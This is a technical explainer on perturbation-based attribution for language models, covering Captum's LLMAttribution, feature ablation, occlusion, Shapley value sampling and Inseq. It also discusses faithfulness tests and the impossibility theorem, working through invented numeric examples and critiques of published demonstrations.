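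The `attr_target` argument of `LLMAttribution` sets the scale. The default is `"log_prob"`, and `"prob"` converts the total and each token's value into probabilities. `"prob"` suits only short targets, because the probability of a long text is always close to zero.

Miglani and colleagues also describe targets defined by a custom function, such as the entropy mentioned earlier, but `LLMAttribution` accepts only the two options above. A comment in its source code lists custom functions as work still to do. A contrastive score doesn't need a custom function, because the user can score "France" and "Belgium" in separate calls and subtract the results, with the same random seed for both calls if the method uses random orders.

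### The four classes

Captum has two classes for Shapley values, one that samples feature orderings and one that evaluates all of them. The table compares the number of evaluations for each method at its default settings. Occlusion has no default window, so its count uses a window of two features.

| Class | Evaluations for d features | d = 3 | d = 5 | d = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `FeatureAblation` | d + 1 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
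| `Occlusion`, window of 2 | d | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| `ShapleyValueSampling` | 25d + 1 | 76 | 126 | 176 |
| `ShapleyValues` | d × d! + 1 | 19 | 601 | 35,281 |

`ShapleyValues` evaluates the same prompts repeatedly because it adds the features one at a time in every possible order. Seven features give only 128 different prompts, but the class makes more than 35,000 evaluations. According to its documentation, it is recommended for fewer than seven features, and a version that needs only 2ᵈ evaluations for d features is planned. Its result is exact, and for up to four features the current version also takes fewer evaluations than sampling, so it is the better choice for the prompt about Anna.

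`ShapleyValueSampling` draws its feature orders from PyTorch's random number generator and has no seed argument, so two identical calls can give different scores. Calling `torch.manual_seed(0)` first makes a run repeatable but doesn't make the scores more accurate.

`LLMAttribution` also accepts `Lime` and `KernelShap`, but these return scores only for the whole target, so `token_attr` is empty and plotting it causes an error. The attribution classes can evaluate several perturbed inputs in one batch through the `perturbations_per_eval` option, but it should stay at 1 here because the wrapper handles only one prompt at a time.

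### Occlusion inside LLMAttribution

Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes*, the reference page for the wrapper, doesn't name `Occlusion` among the supported methods. The wrapper nevertheless accepts it, because Captum defines `Occlusion` as a subclass of `FeatureAblation`, and the wrapper's type check lets subclasses through. The window size is a required argument, so a call without it fails. The wrapper passes additional arguments on to the method, which means that this call should work:

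```python
from captum.attr import Occlusion

occ_attr = LLMAttribution(Occlusion(model), tokenizer)
result = occ_attr.attribute(
    inp, target=" France", sliding_window_shapes=(2,)
)
```

The window slides over the vector of features. In a template, neighbouring features are neighbouring gaps, however many fixed words separate them. But if the user supplies the features as a dictionary, the window follows the dictionary's order, which may differ from the order in the text.

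The documentation doesn't cover this combination, so it makes sense to check it on a small prompt. The prompt about Anna needs only three values of v, one for the full prompt and one for each window. The user can get these directly from the model and average them by hand. With the invented values, the three scores should be 4.2, 2.7 and 1.2.

### Orders and trials

In Shapley value sampling, `n_samples` sets the number of random orders in one run. The `num_trials` setting, which works with any method, repeats the whole run with the same target and averages the results. With fixed baselines, four trials of 25 orders are as accurate as one trial of 100. Repeating feature ablation with fixed baselines gives the same numbers each time.

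The difference between the two settings matters when the baselines are random. If the baselines are given as a function, Captum calls it again for every perturbed prompt. Suppose the function replaces "Paris" with either "Rome" or "Lyon". With the default of one trial, feature ablation gives "Paris" a score of either 1.5 or −0.1, depending on which word is drawn. The average of these scores is 0.7, and the average over 20 trials is usually within about 0.35 of 0.7.

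In Shapley value sampling, the replacements can also change between two steps of the same order. For example, the prompt might place Anna in Rome before "French" is restored and in Lyon afterwards, so the score of "French" includes the effect of changing the city. This noise averages out over many orders, but the noise in the starting point remains because Captum evaluates the prompt with every feature replaced only once per run and uses that result for every order. Even with 1,000 orders, the scores always add up to the difference between the result for the full prompt and the result for that one random draw, and only running more trials adds starting points.

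### Caching and versions

Captum runs the model once for each target token, although a single pass over the prompt and the target would be enough. The option `use_cached_outputs`, which is on by default, saves the keys and values of tokens already processed. For a prompt of 500 tokens and a target of 20, each evaluation then processes 519 tokens instead of 10,190, but still takes 20 calls to the model. Captum also rebuilds the cache for every perturbed prompt, so unlike AttriBoT, it doesn't reuse the computation for beginnings that prompts share.

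Caching also requires a model with the usual functions for generating text. A user on the PyTorch forum (*Why do captum's perturbation and IG treat input & target differently?*) applied the wrapper to a BERT model that chooses between given answers, and the call failed because the model lacked one of these functions. Turning caching off wouldn't have been enough, since the wrapper also expects a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The user has to call `FeatureAblation` directly for such a classifier.

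Captum 0.7.0 introduced `LLMAttribution`, and version 0.8.0 added caching, according to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum*. piwheels' *captum* page lists the release dates as December 2023 for 0.7.0, March 2025 for 0.8.0 and 17 April 2026 for 0.9.0. Version 0.9.0 requires at least Python 3.10 and PyTorch 2.3, according to PyPI's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*.

The wrapper defaults described here come from its source code just before version 0.9.0. The input classes' defaults have not changed since at least 2024, according to Captum's *Utilities* page. In an installed copy, `help(LLMAttribution.attribute)` shows the current arguments. Code copied from the paper by Miglani and colleagues fails at the first line because it imports `TextTemplateFeature`, but the released class is called `TextTemplateInput`. Captum's official tutorial, *Llama2 LLM Attribution*,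 is a better starting point.

### Why the model mentions golf

Miglani and colleagues demonstrated the software on two prompts. The first prompt is "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include", and the target is "playing golf, hiking, and cooking." The table shows their scores from Shapley value sampling and adds the sums.

| Feature | Golfing | Hiking | Cooking |
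|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 0.466 | −0.264 | −0.452 |
| Palm Coast | 1.081 | −0.876 | −0.270 |
| FL | 0.607 | −0.362 | −0.351 |
| lawyer | 0.758 | −0.197 | 0.033 |
| His | 0.222 | −0.065 | −0.258 |
| Sum | 3.134 | −1.764 | −1.297 |

These scores must be changes in log-probability, measured in nats, although the paper describes them as effects on the probability of each hobby. Nats are the default in the code, and Palm Coast's score of 1.081 is too large to be a change in probability, which can't exceed 1. That score means the city made golfing almost three times as probable on average. The five features together raised the log-probability of golfing by 3.13 nats, making it about 23 times as probable. They reduced the probability of hiking to about a sixth of its previous value and that of cooking to about a quarter.

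All of these changes are relative to the baselines, which the code in the paper's appendix draws at random. The city is Seattle or Boston, the state is WA or MA, and the occupation is one of five. The name and pronoun come as a pair, either "Sarah" and "Her" or "John" and "His". That makes 40 possible replacement prompts, half of which contain a mismatch such as "Seattle, MA" because the city and state are drawn separately. The code leaves `num_trials` at 1, so if the software already worked as it does now, the sum of 3.13 compares the full prompt with only one of the 40.

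The baselines also affect what the scores mean. The negative score of Palm Coast for hiking may reflect Seattle, a city near mountains, as much as Palm Coast. Miglani and colleagues point to the scores of "Dave" and "His" as potentially biased associations with gender. But half of the draws replace "Dave" with "John", another man's name, so the score for "Dave" mixes the effect of gender with that of the particular name. Half of the draws also leave "His" unchanged, which probably makes its score smaller than a comparison with "Her" alone would.

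The order of the hobbies can also affect the scores. The target is fixed, so golf is already in the model's context when it reaches hiking. The scores for hiking could be different if hiking came first.

One prompt can show that a model made an association in one sentence, but not that it does so in general. The text doesn't name the model or give margins of error, and the result is hard to reproduce because of small differences between the table and the code, such as "Palm Coast" in the table and "Palm Beach" in the code. A test for gender bias could treat the name and pronoun as one feature, compare many men's names with many women's names, and repeat this for other cities, occupations and sentence structures. If men's names still made "golfing" more likely across these prompts, the claim would have much better support.

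### Four examples that lowered the score

The second demonstration is the film-review prompt from earlier. The table shows the score of each labelled example for the model's response, "Positive".

| Example in the prompt | Label | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| "The movie was ok, the actors weren't great" | Negative | −0.041 |
| "I loved it, it was an amazing story!" | Positive | −0.275 |
| "Total waste of time!!" | Negative | −0.209 |
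| "Won't recommend" | Negative | −0.040 |

The code uses the exact class, `ShapleyValues`, so these numbers contain no sampling error. They add up to −0.565 nats (again the default unit), so the response was only 57% as probable with the four examples as without them. Since no probability is above 1, the response had a probability of at most 57% with all four examples. The examples therefore made a real difference to an easy question, which Miglani and colleagues call surprising.

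Part of the effect may come from the text that introduces the examples. The template function adds the sentence "Here are some examples of movie reviews" and a short explanation whenever the prompt includes at least one example. This introduction is added along with whichever example is restored first, so the Shapley values divide its effect equally among the four examples. If the introduction alone lowered the log-probability by 0.16 nats, each example would get −0.04 from it, which is the entire value of two of the examples. Keeping the introduction in every version of the prompt would remove its effect from the Shapley values, but the version with no examples would be odd because it would still include the introduction.

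The code doesn't supply a target, so the model generates one, which may include a full stop or an end-of-text marker. If it does, the examples could also have lowered the score by changing how the model ends its answer, without making it less sure that the review was positive. The rows of `token_attr` would show whether this happened, but the paper reports only the totals. As with the first demonstration, the result comes from one review and one set of examples, so it doesn't show that labelled examples generally reduce a model's confidence.

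### Occlusion in Inseq

Inseq runs Captum's `Occlusion` class on the token embeddings, a table with one row per token and one column per dimension, rather than on a vector of present and absent features. The default window is one row high and as wide as the embedding, so it replaces one whole token vector at a time. Users can make the window taller to cover several neighbouring tokens. A narrower window would replace only part of a vector, and Inseq stops with an error if the resulting scores differ within a token.

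The table compares this with text-level ablation in Captum.

| | Captum, `FeatureAblation` with a template | Inseq, occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| What it replaces | any chosen word or phrase | one token by default |
| Replacement | text chosen by the user | a baseline vector |
| Number of tokens | can change | stays the same |
| Sign of the score | kept | removed |
| Earlier output tokens | not scored | can be scored |

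Inseq returns the absolute value of each score, which is its most important difference from Captum for interpreting the scores. In the prompt about Dave, Palm Coast would score 1.08 for golfing and 0.88 for hiking, and you couldn't tell from the scores that the city supported one hobby and counted against the other. To find the direction, a reader has to calculate the change in probability separately or use Captum.

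The same score can therefore have opposite meanings in the two libraries. Replacing "Paris" with "a city" lowers the log-probability of "France" from −0.8 to −1.0, and Captum reports 0.2. Suppose, as an invented example, that replacing the vector of "Paris" with Inseq's baseline vector raised the log-probability to −0.6. With scores measured in nats, Inseq would also report 0.2, even though the replacement made "France" more probable.

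The sizes of the scores can also differ because the two libraries compare "Paris" with different baselines. The phrase "the Eiffel Tower" is one feature in the template but at least three tokens in Inseq. If the tokenizer keeps "Eiffel" as one token, hiding it leaves "the" and "Tower", and hiding "Tower" leaves "Eiffel", from which the model can probably guess the rest. All the tokens of the phrase could then score close to zero even if the model relies on the phrase to predict "Paris". A window as long as the phrase would avoid this by hiding all its tokens at once, but at other positions the window could hide part of the phrase together with neighbouring tokens.

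Inseq can score earlier output tokens, which helps with long answers. Captum's wrapper scores only prompt features, but a user can get a similar result by moving the answer generated so far into the template and scoring the next token as the target. A fair comparison of the two libraries also requires the same output scale and the same replacement, because differences in these settings alone may make their scores disagree.

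## Testing whether the scores are right

Attribution scores are faithful if they match what the model relied on, plausible if they look right to a person, and stable if a repeated run gives the same result. None of these properties guarantees another. A program that always gave the first word of a prompt the highest score would be stable, but its scores would not depend on the model. If a prompt contains "Paris" and "French" and the model answers "France", a high score for "Paris" looks plausible even if the model relied only on "French".

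*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* traces the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness to ERASER, a 2020 benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues. It measures plausibility by comparing an explanation with the passages that people marked as reasons for the answer. Agreement with people is a poor test of attribution scores, because a model can use bad evidence, and faithful scores then have to disagree with the human annotations.

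People's judgments of an explanation can differ from the results of automated tests, as they did in a study by Monteiro Paes and colleagues. They showed 88 machine learning practitioners news summaries with parts of the source text highlighted. One set of highlights was based on the log-probability of the summary, and the other on the similarity between the original summary and newly generated ones. Significantly more participants thought the similarity scores better explained how the model had written the summary, but the log-probability scores did well on all three measures of output change in the automated tests. The participants couldn't see what the model had used, so their answers measure plausibility. Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that access to text alone may sometimes be as good as access to log-probabilities, but people's impressions are weak evidence for that.

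### Repeating the run and changing the baseline

The easiest check is to run Shapley value sampling again with a new random seed and compare the rankings. In the example about Anna, the two places have the same Shapley value, so two runs of 25 orders rank them differently half the time. Both places almost always score higher than "French", with one of them falling below it in only about 0.4% of runs.

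Comparing the set of top features is therefore better than comparing their exact order. A rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, drops to 0.5 when the two places swap ranks, although the swap is meaningless. If the top set changes between runs, the sample is too small.

The same check applies to Kernel SHAP. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), which scores the documents that a search system puts in a prompt, found that Kernel SHAP's estimates became much worse with few samples. The paper uses ten evaluations per document, or every combination of documents if that takes fewer evaluations, so the values are exact for up to five documents.

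Feature ablation uses no random sampling, but its scores can still vary slightly between runs. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the result through rounding. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* notes that log-probabilities can shift in this way even when the generated text stays the same, and that low-precision arithmetic makes the shifts larger. Evaluating the full prompt several times shows how large they are. If v varies by 0.05 nats between identical runs, a score of 0.03 is too small to distinguish from that variation.

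The next step is to change the baseline. With the invented numbers from earlier, feature ablation ranks "Paris" below "French" when the baseline is "a city", above it when the baseline is "Rome", and last when it is "Lyon". Anyone who claims that "the city mattered most" therefore needs to say which baseline they used.

In feature ablation, changing the baseline for "Paris" affects only the score of "Paris". In Shapley value sampling, it can change every score, because the method also evaluates the other features with that baseline in place, so the whole run has to be repeated.

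### Comparing with random scores

A test result needs a baseline, and the simplest one comes from giving the features random scores and running the same test. In Horovicz and Goldshmidt's test of TokenSHAP, random scores produced about half of the gap that seemed to support their method.

For a long prompt, 19 random rankings are a reasonable number. If the real ranking were no better than random, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of beating all of them. The test takes one evaluation per ranking for each number of deleted features. A claim about a method in general needs tests on many prompts.

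### Deleting the top features and keeping only them

Deleting the top-scored features together measures whether the output needed them. Keeping only those features measures whether they are enough. DeYoung and colleagues defined both measures for classifiers, where v is the probability of the predicted class. For generated text, v can be the log-probability of the original response. If Tₖ is the set of the k features with the highest scores, the two measures are:

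comprehensiveness = v(all) − v(all without Tₖ)

sufficiency = v(all) − v(only Tₖ)

Good scores give high comprehensiveness, meaning the response becomes much less likely without the selected features, and low sufficiency, meaning it stays almost as likely when only those features remain. Dividing both measures by the number of output tokens makes responses of different lengths easier to compare. The ranking should run from the most positive score to the most negative. Ranking by absolute size would also put features that made the response less likely near the top, and deleting those raises v.

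The table applies both measures to the example. The last row is the average over all possible rankings.

| Ranking | Comprehensiveness, k = 1 | Comprehensiveness, k = 2 | Sufficiency, k = 1 | Sufficiency, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 1.0 | 1.2 | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| Shapley values | 0.2 | 4.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Random | 0.47 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.47 |

Ablation ranks "French" first, and deleting it lowers the log-probability of "France" by 1.0 nat. Ablation's top two are "French" and either "Paris" or "the Eiffel Tower". Deleting such a pair lowers the log-probability by 1.2 nats and leaves "France" with a probability of 13.5%. The top two by Shapley value are "Paris" and "the Eiffel Tower". Deleting both lowers the log-probability by 4.2 nats and leaves a probability of 0.67%.

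Ablation does better on comprehensiveness when the test deletes one feature, and Shapley values do better when it deletes two. On sufficiency, Shapley values do better when the test keeps one feature, and ablation does better when it keeps two. A single value of k can therefore favour either method. Averaged over both values of k, the Shapley ranking has a comprehensiveness of 2.2 (higher is better) and a sufficiency of 1.1 (lower is better), while the ablation ranking has 1.1 and 2.2. A random ranking averages 1.33 on both measures, so ablation does worse than chance on this prompt. This is because it ranks the two redundant features last, so the test doesn't delete both until the very end.

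No ranking can do best at every step here, because the most damaging single deletion is "French" but the most damaging pair doesn't include it. A ranking can therefore lose points because the features interact, even if the scores are correct.

Neither measure accounts for the size of the scores either. The sliding window of two features gave scores of 4.2, 2.7 and 1.2, which add up to 8.1 instead of 5.2. It still passes the test as well as the Shapley values do, because it ranks the same two features highest. Infidelity, introduced by Yeh and colleagues, does account for size. It removes random sets of features, compares the sum of their scores with the actual change in v, and averages the squared differences. Over all seven possible removals in the example, infidelity is 2.1 for Shapley values, 4.1 for ablation and 9.0 for the sliding window, where lower is better.

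### Why these tests are partly circular

These tests also remove text, so they favour methods that remove text in the same way. If infidelity covers only removals of a single feature, ablation has an infidelity of zero and Shapley values have 2.4, because ablation calculates its scores from those same removals. If the test instead weights each removal as Kernel SHAP does, Shapley values have lower infidelity than any other set of scores with the same total, because they are the solution to that fitting problem.

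The scale used to measure output change can also favour a method. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried different measures for calculating scores and for testing them, and the results were usually best when the two measures matched. What replaces a removed word is a further source of bias. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues, 2023) cites work by Pham and colleagues which found that some ways of removing words favour some evaluations.

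The tests also share the out-of-distribution problem. If v drops partly because the grammar is broken, a method that scores words by that drop will give high scores to the words the grammar depends on, and a test that deletes those words will confirm the scores.

A test is more independent of the scores if it uses different replacements from those used to calculate them. For example, scores calculated with "a city" and "a landmark" could be tested with other natural phrases. The test could also let the model write a new response. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* did this by replacing each prompt token with likely alternatives and counting how often the model still gave exactly the same response. The response changed more often when the replaced token had a large positive or negative score than when its score was near zero. This supports the scores without relying on the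 log-probability of a fixed text, although the test still replaces one token at a time.

### Prompts where the evidence is known

A stronger test uses a prompt where the tester already knows which part the model must have relied on. The simplest version plants a fact that the model can't know or guess. Suppose a long prompt includes the sentence "Anna's locker code is 4821" and ends by asking for the code. The model gives the right code a probability of 90% with the sentence and 0.01% without it. The sentence should then score about 9.1 nats and unrelated sentences close to zero, as they do with both ablation and Shapley values.

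A second copy of the sentence makes the test harder. If either copy is enough, ablation gives both a score of zero, while the Shapley value is about 4.6 for each. The zeros correctly predict the effect of deleting one copy, but they don't show where the model could have found the code. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar test for groups of cooperating language models. It duplicates every member and checks whether identical copies receive equal credit. Leave-one-out fails this test. It also missed the reference values in a case without copies, giving three roles shares of 0, 8 and 0 instead of 3, 11 and 0.

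In another version, the tester changes the training data so that a known cue, such as a rare word, decides the right answer, then retrains the model until its accuracy is high. Since the model could not have reached that accuracy without the cue, the cue should get the highest score. Huang and colleagues describe this approach but didn't use it, because retraining ChatGPT was expensive and possible only in limited ways. Jumelet uses a related approach in his thesis, testing attribution methods on models trained on artificial languages whose rules are fully known. The main weakness is that the result applies to a specially trained model. A method that finds one obvious cue there may still fail on a model that combines many weak cues.

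Retrieval tasks offer a more natural test, since the benchmark often records which passage contains the answer. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* notes that documents retrieved for the same question tend to overlap, so the label may omit other passages that also contain the answer. The model may also know the answer from its training, so it is worth checking first that it fails without the passage and succeeds with it.

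### Comparisons on text-generating models

Few recent comparisons on text-generating models include feature ablation, occlusion or Shapley value sampling. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* compares occlusion with LIME, ReAGent, two gradient methods and its own score. It uses seven prompts and six models with 137 million to 1.7 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3. The tests are infidelity, comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a deletion curve, which averages the drop in v as the test removes more tokens.

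The paper presents the results as charts and reports that its own score was better than or close to the others in most cases. Seven prompts are too few for a reliable ranking. Occlusion may also have been at a disadvantage, because the experiment used Inseq, which drops the sign of its scores. Unless the experiment corrected for this, tokens that made the response less likely could rank near the top, and deleting them would lower the measured comprehensiveness.

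Three other papers from 2026 test gradient or attention methods by perturbing the input, without comparing them with the three methods discussed here:

- Tan and colleagues took 60 wrong answers and masked the highest-scoring tokens until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. Two methods that propagate the output back through the network succeeded in every case. A plain gradient method succeeded in 96.7%, after masking an average of 3.7 tokens. With all three so close to 100%, the test hardly separates them.
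- *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) compares its own method with gradient and attention methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using datasets of factual knowledge, reading comprehension and film reviews. On the factual questions it judges faithfulness by ablating individual input tokens. Feature ablation with the same replacement would find the most damaging token every time, because it would be the same procedure as the test.
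- *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) tests attention and gradient methods, ReAGent and random scores on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. It changes the measures that Zhao and Shan used, in which the scores determine how much of each token remains. With those measures, a method that gives generally higher scores can leave more of the prompt intact and look better for that reason alone. The new versions control how much information remains.

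An earlier deletion test, by Monteiro Paes and colleagues in 2024, is more informative about ablation. Ablation did about as well as L-SHAP on most tasks with the smaller models but fell further behind with the largest. These results may not apply to full Shapley value sampling, because L-SHAP varies only neighbouring pieces of the prompt.

Huang and colleagues used film review sentiment to compare occlusion and LIME with word scores that ChatGPT wrote itself. They used five faithfulness measures, including comprehensiveness, sufficiency and how often removing the top-scoring word changed the answer. The three kinds of explanation did about equally well, although they often highlighted different words.

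This may be partly because the tests could not distinguish them. ChatGPT gave its confidence as a written number, such as 0.8 or 1.0. Removing one word from a long review often has too little effect to change that number, so many words can get the same occlusion score. Huang and colleagues also consider this a limitation of the evaluation. A log-probability would capture smaller changes.

### Why the rankings of methods disagree

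In the example, the best method changes with the number of features removed, the scale, and whether the test deletes the top features or keeps them. Redundant text lowers the results of ablation but affects Shapley values less. Methods can also use different features, which matters because deleting a whole phrase does more damage than deleting one of its tokens. A fair comparison needs the same features, replacement and target for every method, and should report results for more than one value of k.

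Agreement between methods doesn't show that their scores are right. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) compared SHAP with two gradient methods and the weights of a simple classifier, scoring features inside a language model rather than tokens in a prompt. The methods' scores correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but they agreed poorly with the measured effects of switching a feature off or strengthening it. Most of the links between scores and effects were no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

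The result may not apply to prompt tokens, but the reasoning does, because methods that share a weakness can produce the same wrong answer. Xie and Al-Moubayed also recommend testing separately whether the scores identify important features and whether they have the right sign. Inseq's occlusion scores can pass only the first test.

### What the impossibility theorem covers

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, whose journal version appeared in 2024, prove that some attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at certain tasks. The theorem covers methods with two properties:

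- Completeness, which is the same as efficiency: the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output at the baseline.
- Linearity: if the model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. This differs from the Shapley axiom of the same name, which concerns sums of value functions.

SHAP, Shapley value sampling with a fixed baseline, and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Feature ablation and occlusion aren't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover them. It doesn't cover plain gradients or LIME either.

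The theorem concerns what happens when one feature changes within some range around its current value. For example, a user might want to know whether raising an applicant's income would raise or lower the predicted chance of getting a loan, or whether small changes to a watermark on an X-ray affect a diagnosis. The user must decide between two possible behaviours from the scores alone. Sensitivity and specificity are the probabilities of deciding correctly in the two cases, each taken for the least favourable model. By the theorem, their sum can't exceed 1, which is what a coin toss achieves.

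The proof uses the fact that these scores depend on how the model behaves far from the current input. For any behaviour near the input and any score, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model that has both by leaving the function unchanged near the input and adjusting it elsewhere. A function that rises near the input and one that falls there can therefore get the same score.

The theorem requires a baseline that reaches outside the range and a set of possible models that includes sufficiently flexible piecewise linear functions, as neural networks do. It covers the worst case among these models, so it doesn't show that the scores mislead on any particular one. In experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, however, SHAP and Integrated Gradients almost always performed close to random guessing. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets but not on the image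 datasets. None of the datasets contained text.

The proof assumes that features vary continuously. Bilodeau and colleagues say it would also work for features with more than a few discrete values, but they don't prove this. A piece of a prompt that is either present or replaced by one fixed phrase has only two states, so the theorem as stated doesn't apply to it. A gap that could hold any city is closer to the theorem's setting. The score of "Paris" against "a city" doesn't determine what would happen if the gap held "Lyon" instead.

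A similar limit applies to the two-state case. A second model in which each place always adds 2.1 nats and "French" always adds 1.0 would have the same Shapley values as the example, but deleting "Paris" would remove 2.1 nats rather than the original 0.2.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task exactly and then evaluating the model directly. They calculate that, if a model's output can't change too steeply, about 20,000 evaluations would be enough to detect more than 90% of cases in which it responds to small changes in ten features, with no false alarms. Questions about prompts often take far fewer evaluations. For example, finding out whether "Lyon" would change the probability of "France" takes one evaluation of the new prompt.

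### What a faithful score leaves open

Even a score that passes every test describes only how the output depends on the input, not how the model computes it. One model might combine "Paris" and "the Eiffel Tower" into an internal representation of the French capital and then retrieve the country. Another might connect each phrase to France separately. If both models give the same eight values of v, every method described here gives them the same scores. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* makes no claims about how a model represents knowledge or reaches a decision. Distinguishing the two models would require looking inside them, for example by changing their internal vectors and measuring the effect.

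The scores also apply only to the prompt that produced them and its perturbed versions. If Anna had moved to Berlin, near the Brandenburg Gate, and taken a German class, the model might have relied mostly on the class. Showing that the model uses landmarks to identify countries would require repeating the measurement on many prompts, with different countries, wordings and orders of the clues.
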